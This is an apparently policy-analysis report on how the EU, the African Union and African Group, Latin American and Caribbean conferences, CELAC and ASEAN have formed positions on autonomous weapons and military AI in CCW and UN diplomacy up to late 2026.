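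A similar argument can be made about autonomous weapons. Russia could refuse to join a treaty, which would then limit its neighbours' armies but not its own. Autonomy also helps against jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that finds the target by itself doesn't need the link for the final approach, so an army that expects to fight a larger one under heavy jamming has good reason to want such drones.

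Supporters of a treaty can answer that the two-tier approach would restrict most of these drones without prohibiting them. A drone that attacks only tanks, in a limited area and for a limited time, would remain lawful under the ICRC's proposal. This answer is weaker for drones that attack soldiers, because the ICRC would prohibit them.

Geography, too, only partly explains which members endorsed the joint statement. Finland has the longest border with Russia of any EU member and has left the mine convention too, but it endorsed the statement. So did Bulgaria and Hungary. Greece, Malta and Cyprus, which are far from the eastern flank, did not.

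Despite the unanimity rule, more ambitious members can act outside the EU. Ireland wrote a joint statement with Brazil and Norway for the expert group's last session in September 2026, and 47 states supported it. The Treaty on European Union requires members to uphold the Union's positions at international conferences. But the EU's position leaves the nature of the instrument open, so Austria can demand a treaty and Poland can prefer existing law without contradicting it.

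### Russia's challenge to the EU's right to speak

The EU began attending CCW meetings as an observer in 1995. It has often devoted its recent speeches there to condemning Russia's war against Ukraine, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. The EU's November 2025 working paper is typical. It has ten paragraphs, including one about autonomous weapons and a longer one about the war, which the EU calls "an affront to everything we work for here".

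Russia responded through the rules of procedure, which a CCW meeting must confirm by consensus, along with its agenda, before it can start work. One party can therefore withhold its agreement until the others accept its terms. In November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties held the whole annual meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The parties met informally again a year later, after Russia refused to confirm the rules without restrictions on observers (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society*, 2024).

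At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that the rules give organisations no automatic right to take the floor. He said Russia would let them speak on that occasion if they kept to their own fields and accused no state, but would otherwise regard the confirmation of the rules as void. He also said that an earlier compromise had failed mainly because of EU countries. The chair took note of his remarks, the committee confirmed the rules, and the meeting went ahead. The EU's speech that morning had not mentioned Russia or Ukraine when the chair stopped it. It is unclear whether the EU left out the war because of the Russian warning.

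Russia raised its demands on 12 and 13 November, when the parties to two CCW protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, held their annual meetings. It said it would accept the agenda only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party reported a breach, the whole segment would have to stop. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

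Ireland, which held the Council presidency, called these conditions "a prospective veto" on observers' speeches. Under Russia's terms, a complaint from a single delegation could end the segment. Germany, backed by other EU members, objected that this would "upend the powers" of the conference president, who normally judges whether a speaker is out of order. The United Kingdom objected to the observers' late slot because it "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected to the conditions, although it shared Russia's opposition to a binding treaty.

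There was no compromise over the weekend. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference had only five days to settle the mandate on autonomous weapons.

The EU had provoked Russia over Ukraine, but the dispute may also have suited Russia because it wanted no new rules. Arguing about procedure uses up time that delegates would otherwise spend on substance, and Russia had objected to campaign groups as well as to the EU. If the EU had never mentioned the war in Geneva, Russia would have lost its main complaint but would still have had an interest in delay.

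Restrictions on observers would also harm the EU less than the ICRC and the campaign groups, which have no member governments to speak for them. All 27 EU members are parties, and any of them could read out the common position during the states' speaking time, as the presidency did before 2009.

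## The African Union and the African Group: two routes to a position

African governments work on common positions on military AI in two places. In Addis Ababa, the African Union (AU) is preparing a Common African Position, a formal document that would set out its members' shared view of AI and security. In Geneva, diplomats from the African states that have joined the CCW agree on the African Group's statements. By the time the CCW review conference opened in November 2026, the African Group had called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the AU had not published its document.

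The AU has one more member than the African Group because the Sahrawi Republic belongs to the AU but not to the UN. Only about half of the group's 54 members are parties to the CCW. Nigeria, like Egypt, has signed the convention but not ratified it.

### The formal route through Addis Ababa

The AU deals with conflicts mainly through its Peace and Security Council, made up of 15 states elected by the members. Under the protocol that created it, the Council acts on behalf of the whole Union. It seeks consensus, but if that fails it can adopt a substantive decision by a two-thirds vote. No government has a veto, and the other 40 AU governments have no vote. An AU position therefore needs the consent of far fewer governments than an EU position does.

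The Council has others draft positions, usually the AU Commission, the Union's permanent staff. A Committee of Experts from the Council's member states can review the draft before the Council considers it. In March 2025, for example, the committee was provisionally scheduled to consider a draft African position on the review of the UN's peacebuilding work, according to the *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) from Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council.

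The African Union Peace and Security Council asked for two positions on AI at once. In the *Communiqué* (2024) from its 1214th meeting, it instructed the special rapporteur on cyberspace at the AU Commission on International Law to prepare a position on how international humanitarian law governs the use of AI in armed conflicts. That commission is an advisory body of lawyers, separate from the AU Commission. The Council also asked the AU Commission for a much broader position on AI and its impact on "peace, security, democracy and development". It wanted this broader position quickly, because world leaders were to discuss AI at the UN's Summit of the Future three months later. The table shows what followed.

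| Date | Meeting | Step towards a common position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Council, 1214th meeting | Requested the two positions, a study and an advisory group |
| 6 March 2025 | Advisory group, first meeting | Began work |
| 20 March 2025 | Council, 1267th meeting | Repeated the request for a position on AI and asked for an African charter on AI |
| December 2025 | Advisory group, Nairobi | Discussed its plans, including how to develop the position |
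| March 2026 | Council, 1334th meeting | Told the Commission to include issues relating to women in the position |
| 16 April 2026 | Council, 1339th meeting | Asked the Commission to finish the study and the position faster |

The Council had wanted a report from the advisory group every six months, so the first was due in December 2024, but the group did not yet exist. The Commission issued the group's terms of reference in February 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). The group's first meeting brought together experts from Africa's five regions, officials from two Commission departments, the UN's information technology office and a network of think tanks. Eighteen months after the original request, the group was still discussing how to develop the position, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*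 (2026).

At the April 2026 meeting, ministers noted progress on a policy brief and asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of the study and the broad position. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) does not mention the narrower position on the law of armed conflict, although that position is closest to the weapons talks. The ministers also retreated slightly from the Council's 2025 call for a charter, advocating instead the "progressive development" of "frameworks/charter" in line with humanitarian law and meaningful human control. Much of the rest of the communiqué deals with data, computing power, funding and African languages. The ministers expressed concern about the "potential weaponization of AI" but did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW.

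By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had submitted either position. The AU was still working on AI in other ways. Whitehead (2026) reported in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* that the AU wanted countries to cover AI threats in their plans on women, peace and security. On 5 November, the Council began a meeting with its EU counterpart in Addis Ababa, with AI governance as one of four topics (allAfrica, *AI, Terrorism Top AU-EU Security Talks in Addis Ababa*, 2026).

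The Council has not had a draft to vote on, so the decision rule cannot explain the delay. The breadth of the request is a more likely cause. A position on AI, democracy and development concerns several Commission departments, and the AU already had a continental AI strategy and a separate white paper from its development agency. Amani Africa warned in 2025 that these texts might not fit together, and Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, still saw a risk of fragmented policy. The Council has also added to the task since making the request, as it did in March 2026.

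Autonomous weapons have been a small part of this work from the start. When the Council's ministers met in March 2025, Youssouf, the Commission's chairperson, spoke mostly about AI as a tool for predicting conflicts, tracking terrorists and detecting fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa* (Youssouf, 2025) mentions autonomous weapons once, in a list of threats that also includes disinformation and cyber-attacks. Dersso and Habu, of Amani Africa, describe the Council's early approach as techno-optimism. They think it became more realistic in April 2026, but they want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and algorithmic targeting, given how many African wars now involve drones.

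### Why the position on cyberspace succeeded

The African Union Peace and Security Council has completed this process on a related subject, state conduct in cyberspace. On 29 January 2024 it unanimously adopted the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024), which sets out in 69 paragraphs how existing law governs that conduct.

Parts of the AU's position are strict. It holds that a state breaks the law whenever it enters computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorisation, even if it does no harm. AU members rejected a minimum threshold of harm because, given the large differences in technical ability between states, a threshold would favour the most powerful. Most African governments probably expect to be the targets of foreign cyber operations more often than to conduct such operations themselves, so their preferences on this point would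 have been close from the start. In the five-member model, a group with such similar preferences can agree on a strict text even if every member has a veto.

Where governments disagreed, the drafters left questions open. The AU reserved its position on countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's breach. It also called for more study of whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, though it leaned towards a narrow reading of self-defence. Morocco objected to a passage describing the ban on the use of force as *jus cogens*, a rule from which no state may depart. A footnote records its reservation, and the Council was still able to adopt the document unanimously.

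Governments also gave up little by agreeing, since the position did not require them to surrender weapons or accept new obligations. The AU described it as a non-exhaustive contribution to a continuing debate and encouraged members to publish their own national statements. The position also covered a single field of law, and the rapporteur at the AU Commission on International Law drafted it. When the Council turned to AI less than five months later, it asked the same rapporteur to draft the position on armed conflict, apparently hoping to repeat the method.

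This approach would suit a legal position on AI in war, but it might not settle much in Geneva. The cyberspace position cites an International Court of Justice finding that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future". Russia and the United States already accept this. The AU would have to take a side on whether states need new rules, a choice the drafters of the cyberspace position could often avoid. A document that only restated existing law would be easier to finish, but both sides in the CCW could quote it in their favor.

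The comparison includes only one finished document, so it cannot show which condition mattered most. The choice of drafter alone was not enough, because the Council chose the same drafter for AI and armed conflict and has not published a result.

### The route through Geneva

The African Group had spoken about autonomous weapons before the Council held its first meeting on AI. Namibia read a statement for the group on 3 December 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers in the expert group. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows that Algeria did so at that year's annual meeting of the CCW parties. Algeria spoke for the group again in August 2026.

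The African Group coordinates in person. A timetable on the United Nations' events site, *African Group meeting on Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2025), shows that the group booked a room at the Palais des Nations for two hours on 29 October 2025, two weeks before the annual meeting of the CCW parties. At the CCW meeting, Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria individually endorsed the joint statement that Brazil had delivered in September, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

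The whole African Group followed at the expert group's March 2026 session, where it supported negotiations based on the rolling text and highlighted its support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots. The group had moved from the lunchtime meeting to a position on a treaty in less than five months.

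On 31 August, the first day of the final session, Algeria spoke again for the African states that are parties to the CCW. The automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) page has the full speech. The group called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations on an instrument" and asked the review conference to adopt a negotiating mandate. It supported the two-tier approach and warned against changes that would weaken the core of the text. It argued that the remaining disagreements should be dealt with in the negotiations and were no reason to delay them.

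Unlike in March, the group did not ask for a binding instrument. Some members may have had doubts about a treaty, but it seems more likely that the group chose the wording with the best chance of being accepted by consensus. The expert group's mandate left the legal form open, and the chair had asked delegations to concentrate on the draft report. Brazil's joint statement, delivered a few minutes later, also called for negotiations on "an instrument" without naming its form.

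The two speeches were otherwise similar, but the African Group added the condition that any measures should not constrain the lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies that states need for security and defence. Most African armies import their advanced weapons, so they have reason to worry that suppliers could use new rules as a pretext for refusing to sell to them. The condition can also help the group agree, because a government that is lukewarm about restrictions may accept them in return for it. Sri Lanka and the Holy See both asked that morning for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, which campaigners want, but the African Group did not.

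Its statement did not prevent members from pursuing their own amendments. South Africa aligned itself with Algeria's speech, then proposed adding a word to the description of a LAWS so that it would cover systems that can "positively identify" a target. The delegate argued that this would bring certainty and make it easier to hold someone accountable. But the change could have had the opposite effect, because the description determines which weapons the rules cover, and a weapon that identifies its targets badly might have fallen outside them.

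The African Group in New York changes its chair every month. In October 2025 the chair was Guinea-Bissau's ambassador, who read the group's speech on outer space and aligned it with that of the Non-Aligned Movement (Sane (2025), in *African Group Statement by H.E. Ambassador Samba Sane*). That autumn the African Group told the First Committee that human control and accountability must remain central to military uses of new technologies. It announced three draft resolutions of its own, on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, a regional disarmament centre and the dumping of radioactive waste, but left the resolution on autonomous weapons to others.

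### Did Addis Ababa approve the Geneva statements?

Neither the AU nor the African Group appears to have published a record of how the 2026 statements were approved. The available evidence suggests that the missions in Geneva agreed on them with their own capitals, as most negotiating groups do, and that the AU's organs had no formal role.

On 31 August, Algeria's delegate spoke for the African parties to the CCW rather than for the Union. He cited no AU decision, although a decision of the Council would have been an obvious source of authority. The group's wording also differed from the Council's. In April the Council's ministers had called for "meaningful human control". In August the group used "human judgment and control", the language of the rolling text, and added that judgement should come before control and inform it. Diplomats working from a brief written in Addis Ababa would probably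 have kept the Council's phrase.

Informal contact was still possible. The AU has a permanent delegation in Geneva, which could have commented on a draft. Algeria has sat on the Peace and Security Council since 2025, so its foreign ministry was following both processes. The Council had also called in April for "coordinated positions" in multilateral forums, and the Geneva diplomats could reasonably have seen their work as a response.

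The separation let the Geneva diplomats respond to each new draft of the rolling text, while a formal position would have needed a new decision in Addis Ababa for every substantial change. But a group statement commits governments less. The joint statement that Brazil read on 31 August named only four African parties to the CCW as supporters (Cameroon, Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone), and Nigeria associated itself as an observer. These five had each decided to put their own names to the text. Algeria's speech covered the other African parties, some of which may never have studied the draft.

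### Freetown and the members that held back

West African states tried a third route in April 2024, when Sierra Leone hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Freetown for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15 members. In their communiqué, the delegates supported negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions and called for urgent talks to secure meaningful human control. They did not agree on a clear negotiating mandate, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria.

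The conference came two months before the Council's first meeting on AI, and it took a position on a treaty, which the Council has still not done. It had a smaller membership and a single subject. Its host, Sierra Leone, was also committed to the cause and has kept supporting negotiations in both Geneva and New York, as has Nigeria, the largest member of ECOWAS. But no other ECOWAS member appeared in Brazil's list of supporters in August 2026, so the communiqué seems to have turned few of the other participants into active advocates.

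The same two countries and Egypt were the only African co-sponsors of the resolution on autonomous weapons that the First Committee approved in October 2026. The resolution called on the parties to the CCW to negotiate additional rules. Most African states voted for it, while Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. Burundi had voted against the previous resolution in December 2025, and Hassen welcomes its abstention as progress. She still concludes that the African position "might not be as common as hoped".

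Only two of the African Group's 54 members abstained, but one was Burundi, which is a party to the CCW and so was among the countries Algeria spoke for in August when it asked for negotiations. Two months later, Burundi declined to support a resolution with the same request. This can happen in a group that does not give each member a veto. It could also happen if Burundi's missions in Geneva and New York had different instructions, or if the government objected to another passage in the resolution. The move from a vote against to an abstention came after the group had endorsed a treaty in March, so the group's position may have had some influence.

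African governments also have conflicting interests in autonomous weapons. Hassen compares these weapons with foreign-made cluster munitions, which have caused lasting harm to African civilians. She cites a UN report that drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, but adds that such attacks do not prove autonomous targeting. Some African governments use armed drones themselves. An Ethiopian strike killed at least 57 civilians in Tigray in 2022, and Ethiopia's prime minister is now the AU's official champion for AI. A Common African Position on autonomous weapons would have to be acceptable both to governments that fear them and to governments that may want to buy them. The Geneva statement addressed this conflict with its sentence on lawful acquisition.

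The African Group did not get the negotiating mandate it had asked for in August. The review conference postponed the question of a binding instrument until the expert group finishes its work in 2028, according to Jurist, so the AU has two more years to complete its position.

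## Latin America and the Caribbean: positions made at regional conferences

Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted three joint texts on autonomous weapons in 2023, each calling for a treaty. The AU's members are waiting for a standing body to draft their position, but these governments did not wait for one. Two of the texts came from conferences held specifically on autonomous weapons, which the organisers prepared with help from campaigners. The third came from a summit whose members copied most of the first conference's text.

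### The Belén conference

Costa Rica, which has no army, hosted the first conference on 23 and 24 February 2023 in Belén, near San José. It had already helped write a draft protocol on autonomous weapons, which it submitted to the expert group in July 2022 with 12 other delegations, seven of them also Latin American. Diplomats call the draft Protocol VI because the CCW already has five protocols. The conference plan was public by October 2022, when 70 states mentioned it in a joint statement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*.

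The government organised the conference with FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican foundation. It invited officials from the whole region, the UN, the ICRC, academics and campaigners, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Thirteen governments from outside the region, including Russia and the United States, sent observers. Observers had no part in adopting the text, so Russia and the United States could not block it as they can block decisions in the CCW.

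Stop Killer Robots held an international meeting just before the conference. In its closing session, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, vice minister for multilateral affairs of the host country, Costa Rica, said he wanted to move towards a binding instrument "right now", according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). At the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, the president of the ICRC and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch all called for a treaty. Docherty and a colleague later described the conference in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*.

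There seems to be no public record of who wrote the communiqué. Costa Rica is the most likely author, since hosts usually supply the draft, and Guillermet-Fernández and Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan, presented the adopted text. Other governments may have seen the wording early. On the closing day, Peru's government said it sought the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations", according to Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023). The communiqué uses almost the same phrase, though Peru may have taken it from the finished text.

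Nobody reported a vote or a reservation, and it is unclear how many governments took part in the decision. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) reported that all 33 states in the region backed the text. But Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) listed only 29 participants from the region, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four may have agreed without attending, or the host may have counted the whole region.

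In the communiqué, the governments promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They called meaningful human control "paramount" to keep war from becoming more dehumanised and to keep people and states accountable. They did not specify which weapons a treaty should prohibit, how much control is enough or where to negotiate.

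The last omission probably made agreement easier. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the idea of action in the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council, while the sponsors of Protocol VI had written their draft for the CCW. Both groups could accept a promise to develop recommendations for the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

### How a summit copied the text

The Ibero-American Conference brings together Spain, Portugal, Andorra and 19 Latin American states. Its leaders met in Santo Domingo on 25 March 2023, a month after Belén, and adopted short special communiqués on single subjects. In the *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), published by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), the leaders said they were echoing the Belén communiqué and repeated its commitments almost word for word. The operative part even refers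 to "delegates", although the signatories were presidents and prime ministers.

In the Spanish text, the leaders promise to promote the "negotiation" of a binding instrument, but the English version in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the Secretary-General that reproduces states' views, has "urgent negotiation". The translator may have followed the Belén wording, or the governments may have sent the UN a corrected text.

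Spain and Portugal endorsed a binding instrument at this summit, although the EU's common position does not call for one. Belonging to a second group let them go further than all 27 EU governments would together.

### The CARICOM declaration

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) prepared its text over several months. Its members held a workshop in Trinidad in July 2023, where they heard calls for the region to prepare for autonomous weapons, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* (2023). Further consultations followed before the conference met in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September.

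CARICOM's crime and security agency, IMPACS, hosted the conference with support from the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago. Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, were formal partners. The other participants were officials from member states, the ICRC, UN agencies, academics and campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). Costa Rica's ambassador Chan also attended and helped display the finished declaration.

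No drafter's name is public in this case either. *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots* (InDepthNews) quotes Belize telling the conference that it "stands ready to support the declaration for a regional position". This wording suggests that delegates arrived with a draft. The ICRC's regional director urged them to make it strong. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) lists texts that the Organization of American States and two Central American bodies had adopted earlier that year. The accounts of the meeting mention no vote or dissenting member.

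The CARICOM governments were more specific than those that met in Belén. They committed to work for a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons and any that are "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons. This is the ICRC's two-tier approach, including the ban on targeting people, which the rolling text still lacked in 2026.

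Campaigners probably influenced this wording. The campaign had helped to organise both conferences, and the declaration contains the term "digital dehumanisation", which Human Rights Watch had used in its article on the campaign's meeting in Costa Rica. But other passages cover concerns particular to Caribbean governments, such as criminals obtaining the weapons and the weapons' effects on policing and border security.

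The declaration also suited the members by encouraging work in the General Assembly, where every CARICOM state except Montserrat has a vote. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by the British campaign group Article 36, points out that several Caribbean states were not represented in the CCW.

| | Belén communiqué (February 2023) | Ibero-American communiqué (March 2023) | CARICOM declaration (September 2023) |
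|---|---|---|---|
| Binding instrument | Promote its "urgent negotiation" | Promote its negotiation; "urgent" only in the UN's English version | Work towards negotiating one |
| Human control | "Paramount" to maintain it | Same as Belén | "Indispensability" of meaningful human control |
| Weapons to prohibit | Not specified | Not specified | Unpredictable or uncontrollable ones, and any used against people |
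| Forum | CCW and others | CCW and others | General Assembly and other inclusive forums |

### CELAC, the forum that all 33 share

The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) is the only political forum that includes all 33 states of the region and no others. It would be the natural place to form a regional position on autonomous weapons, but its members do not seem to use it for this.

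CELAC's leaders met in Buenos Aires on 24 January 2023, one month before the Belén conference. The drafters in Belén and Santo Domingo cited the resulting declaration only because it recalled a 2014 proclamation of the region as a "Zone of Peace". If it had contained a sentence on autonomous weapons, they would almost certainly have quoted it.

Later records also show little sign of CELAC acting as a bloc. The UN report of 2024 contains a submission from the European Union but none from CELAC. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement both supported a binding instrument at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2023, but does not mention CELAC in its account of that debate. According to the UN transcript of the First Committee's meeting on conventional weapons of 24 October 2025,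 El Salvador, the Dominican Republic and Ecuador all spoke without aligning themselves with a CELAC statement, while Singapore and Algeria each began by aligning themselves with their groups.

CELAC's procedures help explain this. It has no permanent secretariat, so the country holding the rotating chair prepares the summit declaration with its own diplomats and hands the task to another member when its term ends. Members decide by consensus and cannot resort to a vote. Like drafters elsewhere, a new chair tends to start from the previous declaration.

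Much of each declaration therefore repeats earlier ones. In the *Final Declaration of Kingstown*, from CELAC's 2024 summit, leaders recalled a declaration from 2010. In a summit text published by the St Vincent Times, they reaffirmed the principles and positions of all seven earlier summits. This repetition has kept the Zone of Peace in the declarations since 2014. Adding a paragraph on autonomous weapons would need a chair who wanted it and 33 governments willing to accept it.

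In April 2025, Honduras, which then held the chair, stretched the consensus rule by declaring the summit's final text adopted by "sufficient consensus" although Argentina and Paraguay had refused to join it. A chair that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons could try to adopt a paragraph on them in the same way, but it would not be the position of the whole region.

The need for consensus alone cannot explain the omission, because the same 33 states apparently supported the Belén communiqué. It probably mattered more that in 2023 Costa Rica wanted a text, chose the subject and had months to prepare. By CELAC's next summit, more than a year after Belén, Argentina had a new government, and it would have been harder to get all 33 states to agree again.

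### Argentina under a new government

Argentina was one of the 13 original sponsors of Protocol VI in 2022 and took part in the Belén conference. Javier Milei, who is sceptical of UN commitments and close to the United States, became president in December 2023. The first test of the new government's position came on 24 May 2024, when Argentina appeared twice in the replies to the Secretary-General.

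In a joint reply, all 22 Ibero-American states, including Argentina, resubmitted their 2023 communiqué, which called for a binding instrument. In its own reply, Argentina did not ask for treaty negotiations. It described the CCW as the appropriate forum, though it saw some benefit in discussing the subject elsewhere. It wrote that regulation should include non-binding tools such as political declarations and codes of conduct, and insisted that no measure should limit a state's right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies.

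Argentina still held some of its earlier positions, including support for meaningful human control and for the distinction between prohibited and regulated weapons. It also wrote approvingly of its part in proposing Protocol VI. But the sponsors sent the UN a separate joint reply on the same day. They called themselves a group of 16, but only 14 names appear at the top of the reply, with Argentina and Uruguay missing.

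The change of government plausibly explains Argentina's absence, but it cannot explain Uruguay's, because Uruguay had the same president from 2020 until March 2025. Guatemala and Ecuador also changed presidents between the conference and May 2024, and both remained sponsors. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined the group after May 2023. A new president can therefore weaken a country's position, but the new government's policies matter more than the change itself.

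Argentina has since said little about the subject in public. The transcript of its First Committee speech on 24 October 2025, which lacks the opening, contains nothing on autonomous weapons. El Salvador's delegate, who spoke immediately before Argentina's, called for a binding instrument and referred to Protocol VI.

Argentina could move away from the 2023 texts without withdrawing from any of them. The communiqués have no members, reporting duties or renewal date, so a government can keep its name on one and still send the UN a reply with a different emphasis.

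### Did the signatures mean anything?

Argentina did this easily, which supports the objection that conference texts are non-binding and easy to sign. At the Santo Domingo summit, for example, special communiqué number 11 dealt with autonomous weapons, while number 14, SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el Año Internacional de los Camélidos, 2024* (2023), celebrated the coming International Year of Camelids. Twenty-two heads of state and government are unlikely to have negotiated each of these texts in person.

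Most of the region's governments neither build autonomous weapons nor expect to fight an enemy that has them. These similar interests made a strict text easy to accept, as with the AU's position on cyberspace. Many governments had also taken a position before 2023. Eight in Latin America were already sponsoring Protocol VI, and others had supported a treaty through the Non-Aligned Movement.

The signatories' later actions are a better test. The first evidence came at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2023, where Costa Rica spoke for all the CCW parties among the 36 signatories of the Belén and Ibero-American texts, a total that fits the region's 33 states plus Andorra, Portugal and Spain. It called for negotiations on a binding instrument and described a CCW protocol as one way to get there. Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Spain and Venezuela also supported a binding instrument in their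 own speeches. These governments had taken a conference text into a forum where Russia and the United States could oppose it, but they still accepted the open-ended mandate that the meeting adopted.

Costa Rica, which had signed the communiqué, also belonged to the core group of states behind the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn. It could pursue the issue there without being bound by the CCW's consensus rule.

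Any state could answer the UN's 2024 request for views, so the replies allow a broader comparison. Of the 19 Latin American states behind the Ibero-American communiqué, 13 also sent a national reply or joined the group reply on Protocol VI. No CARICOM member sent or joined a reply that the UN received by its 25 May deadline, only eight months after the declaration in Port of Spain.

A state's failure to reply to one consultation is weak evidence that it is indifferent. Small Caribbean missions answer few such requests, and the UN published late replies separately. Brazil sent nothing beyond the joint communiqué, yet in 2025 it led the statement on negotiating from the rolling text. Some other states in the region also became more active later, and Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Peru put forward proposals in the CCW in 2025 and 2026.

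Spain's record is harder to reconcile with the view that the texts mattered. Spain endorsed a binding instrument in Santo Domingo, repeated that endorsement in the CCW that November and joined the 2024 resubmission. By the preparatory meeting of September 2026, it was asking only for further work in the CCW, although the meeting's focus on procedure may partly explain this.

Campaigners measure success by how many states favour a treaty. Stop Killer Robots credited regional meetings with essential momentum in *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) and counted more than 120 states in favour. By August 2026 its count had reached 130, according to its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). If the campaign counts every state behind the Belén communiqué, the region supplies a quarter of that total, including governments that have hardly spoken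 about autonomous weapons since.

The conferences probably changed the positions of Caribbean governments most, since several were not parties to the CCW and had little reason to adopt a view before then. The texts mainly gave Costa Rica, Mexico and the other sponsors of earlier proposals their neighbours' backing for a policy they already held. Costa Rica could then speak in Geneva for a group of states rather than only for itself.

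## ASEAN: agreement among defence ministers

The defence ministers of ASEAN's then ten member states agreed on a text about military AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. Governments meeting in Belén and Port of Spain had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the ASEAN ministers did not mention these weapons. Most of their promises concerned training, shared knowledge and technology.

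### The consensus rule and the choice of ministry

The ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. If consensus fails, the Charter lets the leaders' summit decide how to proceed, but the leaders normally work by consensus too. In practice, one member can block a joint statement. In 2012 the foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, then the chair, would not accept the wording that the Philippines and Viet Nam wanted on the South China Sea.

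The ASEAN Charter lets some members go ahead without the others, under a formula known as "ASEAN minus X", only in carrying out economic commitments and only if all members first agree to use it. A government that dislikes a defence text therefore cannot stand aside while the rest adopt it, which keeps the ceiling at 4 in the five-member model. Members have more freedom once they have adopted something. For example, all of them approved a team to observe the ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand in 2025, but each decides whether to send anyone.

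The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) has existed since 2006 and has its own drafting process. In 2026, a working group of senior defence officials, chaired by a Philippine official, reviewed the draft declaration and statement months before the ministers met, according to Bernama's *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives*. The chair rotates annually among members, and Malaysia held it when the ministers took up AI.

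ASEAN's delegations in Geneva were poorly placed to produce such a text. Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore are parties to the CCW, but most other members are not, so a common position there would have come largely from governments with no say in the decisions. The defence ministers had a regular meeting, officials to prepare it and working groups to carry out the results. Their concerns also differed from those of disarmament diplomats. Defence ministries buy equipment and train soldiers, and in ASEAN they meet mainly to organise cooperation between their armed forces, so it is not surprising that they treated AI as a capability to develop together.

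### What the ministers agreed in Penang

ASEAN (2025) published the result as a three-page joint statement with a long preamble and four commitments. The first is to promote "accountable and responsible use" of AI in the defence sector and to ensure that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". This is the firmest sentence in the text, but the CCW parties, including Russia and the United States, had already endorsed almost the same wording in their 2019 guiding principles.

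The other three commitments concern cooperation. Ministers promised to narrow the gaps in AI between members through training, joint research, technical assistance and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". They also promised to build their collective knowledge through existing cyber defence bodies, and to encourage the working groups they run with outside partners to take up AI "where appropriate".

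Human control appears only in the preamble, where the ministers recognised that military AI needs safeguards, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". They did not list such measures or commit to adopting any. The safeguards are to be consistent with members' "respective obligations" under international law, which lets each government follow the treaties it has already joined. Still, the ministers accepted the word "control", which the US delegation in Geneva rejected a year later.

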